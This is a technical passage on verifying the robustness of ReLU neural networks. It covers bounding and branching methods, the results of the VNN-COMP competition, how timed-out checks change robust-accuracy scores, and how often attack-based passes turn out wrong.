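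A better bounding method would also have shortened the k = 6 run. The relaxed linear program from the mixed-integer encoding has its minimum at x = 0.7 for both networks. Evaluating the k = 6 network at that point refutes the property before any splitting. The k = 4 network satisfies the property there, with a true margin of 0.1, so the verifier still has to split.

### Where the time goes

Three undecided units could combine in eight ways, but only four occur here because the units switch in a fixed order along one line. With many inputs there is no such order, and each additional undecided unit can double the number of pieces. A hundred undecided units allow about 10³⁰ combinations.

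Complexity theory suggests that no clever algorithm will avoid this growth on every query. As mentioned earlier, finding a counterexample is NP-complete for ReLU classifiers and proving that none exists is coNP-complete. Marro and Lombardi prove this for inputs of fixed size and precision, such as ordinary image files, by building classifiers that compute logical formulas. VNN-COMP has a benchmark based on the same idea. Its author generated 100 random formulas with up to 100 true-or-false variables, half of them satisfiable, and turned each into a ReLU network. Every variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. A clause such as "p or q or not r" needs a single unit,

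ReLU(1 − p − q − (1 − r)),

which outputs 1 if all three parts of the clause are false and 0 if at least one is true. More units detect inputs other than 0 and 1, so that a solver cannot cheat with a variable that is half true. A counterexample to the network's property is then an assignment that makes the whole formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network would be fast on every such formula, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm is.

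Running the network once is enough to check a counterexample, but a branch-and-bound proof consists of all the closed pieces, and there may be exponentially many. Nobody knows a form of proof that is short for every robust network, and if one existed, NP would equal coNP, which most theorists doubt.

In the 2025 competition, the stronger tools seem to have gained most of their lead on queries where the property holds. The top two, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, both entered all 16 benchmarks of the regular track. α,β-CROWN found 1,082 counterexamples and NeuralSAT 1,055, a difference of 27, while their proof counts were 1,493 and 1,382, a difference of 111. PyRAT, which placed third and skipped one benchmark, was 64 counterexamples and 419 proofs behind α,β-CROWN.

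These complexity results describe the worst case, and Marro and Lombardi say plainly that their constructed networks need not resemble trained ones. For networks that people actually train, the total number of units is a poor guide to the cost. Tjeng and colleagues measured the following averages on handwritten digits with ε = 0.1:

| Network and training | ReLUs | Undecided ReLUs | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
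| Small convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Same design, adversarially trained | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Large convolutional, trained for provable robustness | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Two layers of 200 units, adversarially trained | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One layer of 500 units, trained for provable robustness by another method | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

The large network has ten times as many units as the adversarially trained one above it, but checking it took a third of the time because its training had fixed the state of most units in the region around each image. On the small network in the first row, 121 undecided units allow 2¹²¹ combinations, but the solver examined an average of 1.91 nodes of its search tree per image. For at least half of the images, it did not have to branch. Checking the full test set of 10,000 images took about ten hours on eight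 processor cores.

The number of undecided units alone doesn't explain the last row, since the large convolutional network has slightly more of them than the 500-unit network, yet the solver was almost seven times faster on it. The difference is probably due to how many wrong classes the solver had to consider. The initial bounds ruled out an average of 6.9 of the nine wrong classes on the large network, leaving about two, but ruled out none on the 500-unit network.

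### How a current verifier works through a query

Verifiers usually run the fast steps first. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen entered in the 2026 competition, has only fast steps. It searches for a counterexample with projected gradient descent, then tries two bounding methods, CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops without branching if neither proves the property. A full verifier then splits the queries that these steps leave undecided, though the order can vary. Agate, another 2026 entrant, runs its attack and its branch and bound in parallel.

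α,β-CROWN, from a team based at the University of Illinois, won the competition in both 2025 and 2026. It does its bounding with CROWN, which replaces each undecided ReLU by two straight lines. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) gives them as follows: the upper line runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), and the lower one is y ≥ α·z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. CROWN substitutes these lines layer by layer until it has one linear function of the inputs that lies below the margin everywhere in the region. The minimum of a linear function over a box is easy to find, since each input simply goes to whichever end of its range makes the function smaller. This is much cheaper than a linear program, and a graphics processor (GPU) can do it for many pieces at once.

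The lower bound on the margin depends on the choice of α. In the k = 4 network, only the second unit's lower line matters, because that unit enters b with a minus sign. The bound is −1.9 with α = 0, no better than interval arithmetic, and −1.54 with α = 0.15, the same as the relaxed linear program. α-CROWN finds good slopes by gradient ascent.

The β in the name concerns splitting. *Closing the Loop* (2026) points out that fixing a ReLU does not by itself improve bounds of this kind, because the method treats units one at a time and has no way to pass on what the split says about the inputs. The k = 4 network shows the problem. On the piece where only the first unit is active, the margin is 2.9 − 4x. If the verifier minimises this over the whole region from −1 to 1, it gets −1.1 at x = 1 and cannot close the piece. But x = 1 does not belong to the piece. The second unit is inactive there,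 which means that x − 0.7 ≤ 0. The β-CROWN method adds this constraint to the function with a weight β ≥ 0:

2.9 − 4x + β(x − 0.7).

Inside the piece, the added term is zero or negative, so the sum never exceeds the margin there, and its minimum over the whole region is a valid lower bound on the margin in the piece. With β = 4, the sum is 0.1 for every x, which is positive, so the verifier can close the piece. In a real network, the verifier has one β for each split and tunes them together with the slopes α.

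Beyond this core, α,β-CROWN can add cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation without removing any real behaviour of the network. It can also branch on functions other than ReLU, such as the sigmoid. For smaller networks, it can pass the query to a mixed-integer solver, with α-CROWN supplying tight values of l and u.

NeuralSAT, from George Mason University, came second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, based it on the algorithm inside modern SMT solvers, so its approach is closer to Reluplex's. It represents each ReLU by a variable that is true when the ReLU is active and false when it is inactive. In its main loop, described in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (2024), NeuralSAT chooses a value for one variable, derives any others that follow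 from it, and then uses linear programming and bounds to check whether a counterexample could still exist under these choices. If not, it works out which choices ruled one out, records that combination as a new rule, called a conflict clause, and goes back to try a different choice.

On the k = 4 network, a solver of this type might begin by assuming that the first unit is inactive. In that case the margin is 0.5 throughout, so no counterexample can exist, and the solver records the rule "the first unit is active". It can then skip the four combinations that break this rule. The run ends with UNSAT when the recorded rules contradict one another. On a large network, a rule learnt in one part of the search can rule out pieces in many other parts, which plain branch and bound would have to bound one by one. NeuralSAT also restarts its search occasionally and keeps the rules it has learnt.

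Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best tools were converging on the same design, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound and runs on GPUs. The runner-up in 2026, vibecheck, combines these methods with a mixed-integer solver. Its developers at Stony Brook University had Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, write it over two months.

### Usual sizes and time limits

The 2026 competition's regular track had 3,373 queries with a combined time limit of 132.2 hours, or about 141 seconds per query. The figures below follow from the benchmark statistics that Ladner and colleagues published:

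| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average limit per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 480 s |
| VGGNet-16 (large photographs) | 138 million | 150,000 | 1,200 s |

Some of the VGGNet-16 queries in the last row let all 150,528 input values vary, but others let only one pixel change, which leaves far fewer units undecided. The row therefore does not mean that verifiers can prove ordinary robustness for networks with 138 million parameters.

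The limits depend more on the total time a competition allows than on the difficulty of the queries. ACAS Xu gets 116 seconds per query because its 186 queries have to fit into six hours. Researchers who choose their own limits often allow more. *FocusBranch* (2026), which checks robustness against changes to a few pixels, allows 1,800 seconds per query and 3,600 for its largest network, and it cites earlier work that allowed five hours. Within its own limits, it verified 2,799 of 3,189 queries. The success rate was 99.8% when three pixels could change and 98.8% when four could, so most of the queries it failed to verify allowed changes to five or six.

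### What an unfinished run knows

When the limit arrives, a branch-and-bound verifier has three things in memory:

- a lower bound on the margin over the whole region;
- the closed pieces, where the property holds, and the open ones, where it has no answer;
- the lowest margin at any input it has run, which is an upper bound on the smallest margin.

The first item is the smallest of the lower bounds on the individual pieces, as *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) explains, so a single piece with a low bound keeps the overall bound low. In the example, the overall bound was still −1.9 after the solver had closed 80% of the region.

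A negative lower bound still proves a weaker property. In one competition benchmark, networks predict the remaining life of aircraft components, and the verifier checks whether the prediction stays within a given range. If the verifier stops with a lower bound of −0.3, the prediction can leave that range by at most 0.3, which an engineer may accept. The same bound is less useful for a classifier, because a rival class that leads by any amount changes the answer.

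The verifier has proved the property on each piece it closed. If it split the inputs, these pieces are boxes, and "the margin is positive for every x from −1 to 0.6" is a proven result about a smaller region. Pieces from ReLU splits are harder to describe, but running the network on a particular input and noting which units are active shows whether that input belongs to a closed piece.

The share of the region that the solver has closed is not the probability that the property holds. That share was 80% for both example networks, and one of them has a counterexample. The number of open pieces does not measure the remaining work either, because the solver splits each piece it fails to close into two. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes a search tree that grows exponentially and a bounding step meant to slow that growth.

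Much of this information never reaches the user. Fukuda and colleagues' algorithm, for example, returns only "true", "false" or "timeout", so anyone who wants the bounds and open pieces has to read the tool's logs or change its code.

Whether a check times out also depends on the verifier. Raghunathan and colleagues developed a bounding method along with the training procedure for the 500-unit digit classifier in the table of solving times. The bounding method proved robustness for 372 test images on which Tjeng and colleagues' complete verifier had reached its 1,200-second limit.

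## Choosing what a timed-out check counts as

People who run a verifier on a few hundred test images usually want a single number, the robust accuracy. A timed-out query does not establish whether the network is robust on that image, so they have to decide how to count it, and that choice can determine which of two networks looks more robust.

### What the counts prove

Suppose a verifier ran on N test inputs, proved V of them robust, refuted F and timed out on T, so V + F + T = N. F includes every input that the network misclassifies even when unperturbed, since such an input is its own counterexample.

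Let R be the unknown number of inputs that really are robust. All V proved inputs are robust, so R is at least V. None of the F refuted inputs is robust, so R is at most N − F, which equals V + T. Dividing by N gives

V/N ≤ robust accuracy ≤ (V + T)/N.

The interval is T/N wide. The counts alone cannot narrow it, because anywhere from none to all of the timed-out inputs could be robust.

Some evaluations leave misclassified inputs out of the denominator, N, which raises the score. If a verifier proves 120 of 200 inputs robust and the network misclassifies 10, the score is 60% over all inputs but 63.2% over the correctly classified ones. Bosman, Berger and colleagues considered only correctly classified images in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. The test accuracy of their first twelve digit classifiers ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%, so this restriction removes many more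 images for some networks than for others.

### Four rules

Any single score involves a guess about the timed-out inputs. If a share r of them is robust, the true robust accuracy is

(V + r·T)/N.

Three common rules each fix a value of r, and a fourth leaves it open:

| Rule | Score | Assumed r | Relation to the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count timeouts as failures | V/N | 0 | lower bound |
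| Count timeouts as passes | (V + T)/N | 1 | upper bound |
| Drop timeouts | V/(V + F) | V/(V + F) | neither bound |
| Report the interval | V/N to (V + T)/N | none | contains it |

Dropping the timeouts gives the score that is hardest to interpret, though it may look neutral. The score always falls inside the interval, and it would be correct if the timed-out inputs were robust as often as the others. There is little reason to expect that, because inputs time out when they are hard for the verifier, and which inputs are hard depends on how the verifier works.

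Timeouts can fall unevenly on violated and robust inputs. *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification* (2026) reports experiments with SYMPHONY, a general-purpose mixed-integer solver, in which most of the queries that should have had a counterexample timed out, probably because SYMPHONY, unlike leading verifiers, does not run adversarial attacks. Dropping the timeouts from such a run would remove most of the violated inputs, and the score would rise unless the robust inputs timed out just as often. With a verifier that starts with a strong attack, the timeouts may be mostly robust inputs, and dropping them would then lower the score.

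### Two models on 200 inputs

Suppose a verifier checks two models on 200 inputs each, with these results:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Proved | 120 | 130 |
| Refuted | 50 | 62 |
| Timed out | 30 | 8 |
| Timeouts as failures | 60% | 65% |
| Timeouts as passes | 75% | 69% |
| Timeouts dropped | 70.6% | 67.7% |
| Interval | 60% to 75% | 65% to 69% |

B leads by five points if timeouts count as failures, but A leads by six if they count as passes and by about three if they are left out. The counts don't support any of these rankings, because B's interval lies entirely inside A's.

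More computing time could settle the question. B has between 130 and 138 robust inputs, and A has 120 plus however many of its 30 timed-out inputs are robust. If at least 19 of those are robust, A is ahead regardless of B's timeouts. If no more than nine are, B is ahead. Between these numbers, B's eight timeouts matter too. If the same share r of timeouts is robust for both models, they tie when

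120 + 30r = 130 + 8r,

which gives r ≈ 0.45. Extra time is therefore best spent on A's timeouts first, since resolving all of B's would still leave the ranking open.

The interval covers only the uncertainty from timeouts. It is not a confidence interval and leaves out sampling error, which matters because 200 inputs are a small sample of those a network will receive in use. Even if every query finished and the result were 65%, the 95% margin of sampling error would be about 6.6 points either way.

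### Counting a timeout as a pass

Since V + T = N − F, the pass rule's score can also be written as

(V + T)/N = 1 − F/N.

The formula no longer includes V, so proofs don't affect the score. A verifier that proves 120 of A's inputs robust and finds counterexamples for 50 others gives A a score of 75%. An attack that finds counterexamples for the same 50 inputs but proves nothing gives A the same score. In both cases, the score means that no one found a counterexample for the other 150 inputs.

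The 75% figure guarantees only that no more than 75% of A's inputs are robust. Attack-based evaluations produce the same kind of number, which *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) calls "an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy". A complete verifier can also provide a lower bound, because V/N guarantees that at least 60% of the inputs are robust.

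The pass rule records each timed-out input as "holds", although the verdict was "undecided". A later reader of the results file cannot tell the 120 proved inputs from the 30 timed-out ones unless the file lists them separately.

### What a shorter time limit does to the score

Suppose a shorter time limit stops the verifier before it finds 20 of A's 50 counterexamples, while all 120 proofs still finish. A then has 30 refutations and 50 timeouts. Its score under the pass rule rises from 75% to 85%, although the network has not changed and the verifier has resolved fewer checks.

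| Run on model A | Proved | Refuted | Timed out | Timeouts as failures | Timeouts as passes | Timeouts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original limit | 120 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 75% | 70.6% |
| 20 refutations lost | 120 | 30 | 50 | 60% | 85% | 80% |
| 20 proofs lost | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 75% | 66.7% |
| No time at all | 0 | 0 | 200 | 0% | 100% | undefined |

Giving the same run more time can only turn timeouts into proofs or counterexamples. Each new proof raises V/N and each new counterexample lowers (V + T)/N, so the interval between them narrows. The score that drops timeouts can rise or fall. If timeouts count as passes, a developer gets the highest score by searching as little as possible, and a verifier that never runs gives every network 100%. If timeouts count as failures, a developer can raise the score by buying more computing time.

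Under the failure rule, a better verifier also raises a network's score even if the network hasn't changed. Tjeng and colleagues switched off features of their verifier one at a time and reran it on one digit classifier. With every feature on, no image timed out. When the verifier computed its initial bounds over all valid images instead of the small region around each one, 0.47% timed out. Counting those as failures would have lowered the classifier's score by up to 0.47 percentage points.

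Published results sometimes need converting from one time limit to another. *FocusBranch* took figures from a competing tool's published results table and reclassified every proof that had taken more than 1,800 seconds as a timeout. Both tools then had the same nominal limit, but they had run on different machines, so the paper did not compare their mean times.

### What researchers do

Counting timeouts as failures is common in work on certified robustness, where the aim is to claim only what the verifier has proved. The benchmark that accompanies the survey *SoK* allows 60 seconds per input and counts timeouts as "non-robust". It also reports accuracy under a PGD attack, so readers have both a lower and an upper bound. *FocusBranch* also keeps unverified queries in the denominator of its verification rate, which is 87.8%.

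Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, score each network by the "number of properties successfully verified", which counts timeouts as failures. They trained ten digit classifiers that differed only in their random seed and gave α,β-CROWN five minutes for each of 100 images. All ten networks were about 99.4% accurate, but at ε = 0.007 the verifier proved an average of 54.3% of the images robust, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points across networks. For classifiers that detect frost in photographs of Mars, the standard deviation reached 11.8 points. The eleven papers that Le and Cao surveyed claimed improvements of 2 to 10 points without giving confidence intervals.

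On this evidence, the five-point gap between A and B could easily be due to the choice of seed. The spread in the scores may also come partly from timeouts, because one seed can produce a network that is just as robust as another but harder to verify. Counting proofs alone cannot distinguish a less robust network from one that is only harder to verify.

The term "robust accuracy" can also mislead, because papers use it for different quantities. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) defines "true robust accuracy" as the share of inputs that are robust. It calls the share that a verifier proves robust "empirical robust accuracy", describes it as a lower bound on the true value, and then shortens the name to "robust accuracy". *Stop Walking in Circles!* reports robust accuracy as the share of inputs that survive an attack, which is an upper bound. Two papers could therefore report different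 robust accuracies for the same network and both be correct.

MATLAB, a widely used engineering program, keeps undecided queries separate. MathWorks' *verifyNetworkRobustness*, a function in one of its add-ons, labels each input "verified", "violated" or "unproven". The examples in its documentation give very different intervals:

| Example | Verified | Violated | Unproven | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
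| 500 digits, ε = 0.1, CROWN | 38 | 0 | 462 | 7.6% to 100% |
| 500 digits, ε = 0.01, α-CROWN | 493 | 2 | 5 | 98.6% to 99.6% |
| 20 digits, ε = 0.01, CROWN and PGD | 4 | 13 | 3 | 20% to 35% |

The unproven inputs in the first row result from loose bounds, not a time limit, but we still have to choose how to count them. The bounding method proved 38 images robust and refuted none, so the score would be 100% whether we counted the unproven inputs as passes or dropped them. Dropping them is especially misleading when a method can prove robustness but rarely refutes it. The third row uses a different network and adds a PGD attack, which can find counterexamples and so lower the upper end of the range.

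Some papers drop timeouts, including *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, which reports robustness "excluding timeouts". Researchers also drop them when they compare running times. In *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ₀ Attacks* (2025), two of three runs of a competing tool, CoVerD, timed out on one region. The running-time chart excludes both, though the full tables mark timeouts as "TO". Those runs would have taken at least as long as the time limit to finish, so excluding them made CoVerD look faster.

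*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) separately counts SAT results, UNSAT results, timeouts and out-of-memory runs, with limits of five hours and 16 GB. For one digit-recognition network, it compares methods only on the 104 UNSAT queries that all of them solved, out of 189 in total. This compares the methods on the same solved queries, but leaves out any query that one method solved and another did not.

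Other researchers estimate each input's distance to the decision boundary instead of testing a fixed ε, so a timeout widens the estimated range rather than turning a pass into a failure. Bosman and colleagues tried up to 200 values of ε per image, from 0.001 to 0.399. If the verifier proves robustness at 0.003, times out at the next few values and then finds a counterexample, they record 0.003 as a "conservative lower bound". They call the difference between this bound and the smallest ε with a known counterexample the verification gap. With a limit of one hour per query, timeouts and other failed runs widened this gap for 61 of 2,301 network-image pairs, or 2.7%.

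The search procedure in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) also treats a timeout as a third result and returns lower and upper bounds on the distance. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) plots the lower bounds from its method against upper bounds from PGD across a range of perturbation sizes. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* bounds the share of inputs in a region that violate an ACAS Xu property. It reports the lower and upper bounds after ten seconds, one minute and one hour, so readers can see how much the extra time tightened them.

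None of these papers counts a solver's timeouts as passes, and doing so seems rare in published work. The nearest equivalent is attack-based robust accuracy, but readers usually know that it doesn't prove robustness.

Published scores are hard to compare because papers use different rules and settings. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, complain that the field has no "commonly agreed evaluation protocols". *CTBench*, a benchmark for training methods that aim at provable robustness, similarly criticizes differing training schedules, differing certification methods and poorly tuned settings. When its developers tested the methods under common conditions with careful tuning, almost all the methods did better than originally reported. The gains were about as large as those usually claimed for new algorithms.

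### The case for the pass rule

Counting timeouts as failures can greatly understate the robustness of large networks. If a network is too large for any complete verifier, almost every query times out and the score is close to zero, however robust the network is. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) tests verifiers on queries constructed to guarantee that the property holds. Verifiers still timed out on some of them, and counting those timeouts as failures would be wrong every time. The paper objects to "treating all timeouts as equivalent failures" and relates timeouts to measurable features of a query, such as the share of undecided ReLUs.

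Under the failure rule, a network can score lower after becoming more robust. Bosman and colleagues found that adversarial training made fully connected networks significantly more robust on all three of their image datasets, but the networks generally took longer to verify. With a fixed time limit, more checks may then time out and count as failures. The researchers concluded that complete verification took too much computation to give dependable results for their convolutional networks on colour photographs and traffic signs.

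A strong attack can give a more useful estimate in such cases. The digit classifier mentioned earlier also had a proven lower bound, so its AutoAttack score could be at most 0.64 points too high. A weak attack's score can be off by far more, as it was for the broken defences.

Evaluators can use the pass rule honestly if they treat its score as the result of an attack. They should call the score an upper bound, or accuracy under a named attack, and not "verified" or "certified" accuracy. They should also run a strong attack, adapted to the network, on every input that timed out, because a timeout from a solver like SYMPHONY, which does not attack the network, is poor evidence that no counterexample exists. They should fix the attack and the time limit before seeing the results and use the same ones for every model they compare. Otherwise, a cut in the time limit like the one that raised A's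 score to 85% could go unnoticed. They should publish V/N and the number of timeouts next to the score.

Even then, the score supports only claims about a network's average behaviour on a set of inputs. Many safety properties, such as the ACAS Xu one described earlier, involve a single query. If that query times out, N = 1 and the interval runs from 0% to 100%. Counting the timeout as a pass would mean assuming that the property holds, which is what the verifier was meant to determine.

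### What to report

A paper should report at least V, F and T, along with the number of misclassified inputs in F, so that readers can calculate the score under any of the four rules. The interval for A fits on one line, for example "120 proved, 50 refuted, 30 timed out; robust accuracy between 60% and 75%."

T should include every query that ended without a verdict, but the report should break it down by cause, because more time helps with only some causes. In one part of Bosman and colleagues' experiments, 3,432 queries timed out and 6,205 ran out of memory. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tested verifiers on programs that implement neural networks, with a limit of 900 seconds. More than half of the inconclusive runs ended close to the limit, but almost a third ended within the first few seconds, which suggests that many tools rejected queries they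 could not handle and that a longer limit would not have helped them.

The time limit needs a note on what it covers as well as a number, because it may apply to only part of the work. Tjeng and colleagues applied their 1,200-second limit to the final solving stage. On the digit classifier from the feature tests, that stage took an average of 0.08 seconds per image, while computing the bounds beforehand took 3.44 seconds. Processor time and elapsed time can also differ. When Bosman and colleagues ran eight queries in parallel instead of one, the average elapsed time per image fell from 9,781 to 4,433 seconds, but the processor time rose from 10,162 to 27,234 seconds.

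Hardware affects how much a verifier can do within the time limit. Le and Cao wanted to match a machine from the VNN-COMP competition but did not have its graphics processor, so they used a quarter of a newer one with similar arithmetic speed. They also used a single processor core, because the competition script for α,β-CROWN used only one. With these details, others can judge whether a timeout on their own machine means the same thing. The description should also include memory, especially if several queries share it.

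The description of the attack should cover the points listed earlier for a failed search and specify whether the attack ran on every input or only on those the verifier left undecided. If no attack ran, the report should include that fact, because the upper end of the interval then depends entirely on the counterexamples the solver happened to find.

Publishing the verdict for each input is also useful because it lets someone with a different verifier work on the timeouts alone and combine the results, since an input belongs in V if any sound verifier has proved it robust. König and colleagues found that the leading verifiers often solve different queries, so a second verifier may resolve some of the first one's timeouts without a longer limit.

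## How often a pass without proof is wrong

A pass without proof is wrong when a counterexample exists that neither the search nor the solver found. Nobody can count these errors while the queries are undecided, so the evidence comes from queries that an exact solver or a better tool settled later. Among those queries, the error rate ranges from well under 1% to about half, depending on the attack, how close the true distances are to ε, and why the query was still undecided.

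### Attack distances and exact distances

In 2023, Marro and Lombardi measured how closely attacks estimate the true distance to the decision boundary. They trained 18 small classifiers, nine for handwritten digits and nine for CIFAR-10 photographs, using each of three training methods on three architectures per dataset. The networks had 1,922 to 79,510 parameters. On about 2,300 test images from each dataset, they ran seven attacks and kept the smallest change to each image that altered the network's classification. They then computed the exact distance with MIPVerify, Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier. The only similar evaluation they knew of, from 2017, had tested one attack on 90 images.

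The best of the seven attacks overestimated the true distance by an average of 4.09% on digits and 2.21% on photographs. Individual attacks did much worse:

| Attack | Average overestimate, digits | Average overestimate, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11% | 19% |
| Basic iterative method (an older relative of PGD) | 11% | 20% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 18% | 11% |
| DeepFool | 22% | 6% |
| Brendel–Bethge | 19% | 509% |
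| FGSM | 44% | 32% |
| Random noise | 414% | 1,207% |
| Best of all seven | 4.1% | 2.2% |

The figures for single attacks cover only the images on which the attack succeeded. Even a weak attack can improve the pool. Brendel–Bethge by itself was very inaccurate on photographs, but removing it from the pool raised the average overestimate on photographs from 2.21% to 2.54%, while removing FGSM and random noise changed nothing.

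More computing time made little difference. A quicker set of attack settings, which took about eight hours on one desktop computer, gave average overestimates of 4.65% and 2.04%. Marro and Lombardi also fitted a straight line from the attack's distance to the exact one. It accounted for nearly all the variation in the exact distance, with an average R² of at least 0.99 for both datasets and both settings. The overestimate differed between networks, though. With the slower settings, it was 0.26% on one photograph classifier and 8.76% on one digit classifier.

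### From distances to wrong passes

An overestimate of 4% does not mean that 4% of passes are wrong. Let d be the true distance for an image and d′ the distance that the attack found. The attack passes the image if d′ > ε, and the pass is wrong only if

d ≤ ε < d′.

An image passes wrongly only when d, its true distance to the nearest adversarial example, is below ε but the attack's estimate of d is above ε. If the attack overestimates every distance by 4% and ε = 0.1, the wrong passes are the images with d between about 0.0962 and 0.1.

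The number of images in that band depends on the network. Suppose the distances of 1,000 images are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2. About 19 images lie in the band, and the attack passes 519, so 3.7% of its passes are wrong. If the distances are instead spread evenly between 0.09 and 0.11, about 192 images lie in the band, and 28% of the passes are wrong, even though the attack is equally accurate.

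The errors are regular enough to correct. Marro and Lombardi fitted a line that lowers each attack distance so that only about 1% of images have a true distance below the corrected value. On images not used for fitting, this share was between 0.91% and 1.30% in 35 of 36 combinations of network and attack settings, and 4.14% in the other. An image can pass wrongly only if its corrected distance is still too high, so these shares are also upper limits on the share of images that pass wrongly at any ε. However, the correction requires exact distances for many images on the same network, and when those are available there is little need for an attack-based estimate.

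The study also leaves out the images that matter most for timeouts. MIPVerify had up to 120 seconds for each exploratory run and 7,200 seconds for a main run. Marro and Lombardi dropped every image on which it crashed for at least one network, which left 2,241 digits and 2,269 photographs. They then excluded the cases where it had not found the exact distance, an average of 11.95% for digits and 16.30% for photographs. For one photograph classifier, this excluded 44% of the images. The overestimates of 2% to 5% therefore apply only to cases where MIPVerify found the exact distance. The attacks may be just as accurate on the others, but this experiment does not establish that.

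The networks were also small and not very accurate, because MIPVerify had to be able to handle their architectures. The photograph classifiers got between 32% and 56% of test images right. None of the networks used defences that obstruct gradients, which have made attack-based estimates of robustness too high by far more than a few percent.

### PGD checked against exact counts

Tjeng and colleagues (2017; conference version 2019) compared PGD with exact verdicts at a fixed ε. Their verifier reached a verdict on every test image for five classifiers of digits. For one of these, the classifier described earlier, counterexamples exist for 4.38% of images at ε = 0.1. PGD found counterexamples for 4.11% and passed the other 95.89%. It therefore wrongly passed 0.27% of all images, which is 0.28% of the images it passed.

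The same calculation for all five gives:

| Classifier and ε | Violated | Found by PGD | Share of PGD's passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 0.1 | 4.38% | 4.11% | 0.3% |
| Two layers of 200 units, 0.1 | 9.74% | 9.03% | 0.8% |
| Convolutional, 0.2 | 10.68% | 9.54% | 1.3% |
| Convolutional, 0.3 | 25.79% | 22.70% | 4.0% |
| Convolutional, 0.4 | 48.98% | 39.22% | 16.1% |

The four convolutional classifiers have the same design, but each was trained for its own ε. Part of the rise comes from the larger number of violated queries, but PGD also became worse at finding violations. The "violated" column again includes misclassified images, which need no search. Among correctly classified images that have a counterexample within ε, PGD missed 11% at ε = 0.1 and 43% at ε = 0.4.

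Tjeng and colleagues sorted the images that had a counterexample within ε by the distance to the closest one. PGD nearly always found a counterexample when the closest was near the original image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. Their explanation is that, as on the k = 6 network, only some starting points lead to a counterexample, and probably fewer do when the closest counterexample lies near the edge of the region. They add that someone could exploit this by training a network to have as many counterexamples as possible just inside ε, so that it looks robust when tested with PGD but isn't.

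PGD had a single random start per image in this analysis, so 16% is not the error rate of a modern attack suite.

On the sixth digit classifier, which has 500 units, the verifier timed out on 16.45% of images. PGD passed 88.49% of the test set. The verifier refuted some of these passes and left others undecided, so between 3.2% and 21.8% of the passes were wrong. The bounding method mentioned earlier proved 372 of the roughly 1,645 timed-out images robust, which lowers the upper figure to 17.6%.

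Tjeng and colleagues modified this network by setting the smallest 80% of the weights in its first layer and the smallest 25% in its second to zero, then rescaling the others. Test error rose only from 4.18% to 4.22%, but timeouts fell to 3.23% of images, and the violated share was between 15.03% and 18.26%. If the original network's violated share was in the same range, between 4% and 24% of its timed-out images were violated. This is a guess, because the two networks differ.

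### Timeouts are not a random sample

An error rate measured on finished queries need not apply to the unfinished ones, because timeouts can fall unevenly on violated and robust inputs, as they did with SYMPHONY. Suppose an attack has failed on 1,000 queries, of which 950 hold and 50 are violated. A complete verifier then works on all of them. It times out on 20% of those that hold and on 60% of those that are violated. (These rates are assumed, not measured.) That gives

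950 × 0.2 = 190 timeouts where the property holds

50 × 0.6 = 30 timeouts where it is violated.

Someone who passes all 220 timeouts is wrong on 30 of them, or 13.6%, although only 5% of the original queries were violated. The calculation is simplest with odds:

odds of "violated" after a timeout = odds before × (timeout rate if violated ÷ timeout rate if it holds).

Here the odds that a query is violated rise from 1 to 19 before the timeout to 3 to 19 after it. If the verifier timed out equally often on violated and non-violated queries, the error would stay at 5%. If it were good at finding counterexamples and timed out on only 10% of the violated queries, the error would fall to 2.6%.

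The convolutional classifier at ε = 0.1 provides measured rates. Tjeng and colleagues usually ran their verifier with Gurobi, a commercial solver for mixed-integer problems, and with it they settled every image. They repeated the experiment with two free solvers, Cbc and GLPK, which left some images undecided. Gurobi's verdicts reveal what those images were:

| Solver | Violated images found | Undecided images | Undecided images that were violated |
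|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 438 | 0 | none |
| Cbc | 430 | 52 | 8 (15%) |
| GLPK | 350 | 380 | 88 (23%) |

The counts are the published percentages applied to 10,000 images. Counting GLPK's timeouts as passes would have been wrong 23% of the time, even though the robustness property was violated for only 4.38% of all images. GLPK timed out on about 3% of the robust images, but on 35% of the correctly classified images that had a counterexample.

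Running an attack would have prevented most of these errors. PGD found counterexamples for 411 images, so at most 27 violated images could have been missed by both PGD and GLPK. GLPK also timed out on at least 292 robust images, so counting the remaining timeouts as passes would have been wrong at most 8.5% of the time.

### Undecided queries in the 2025 competition

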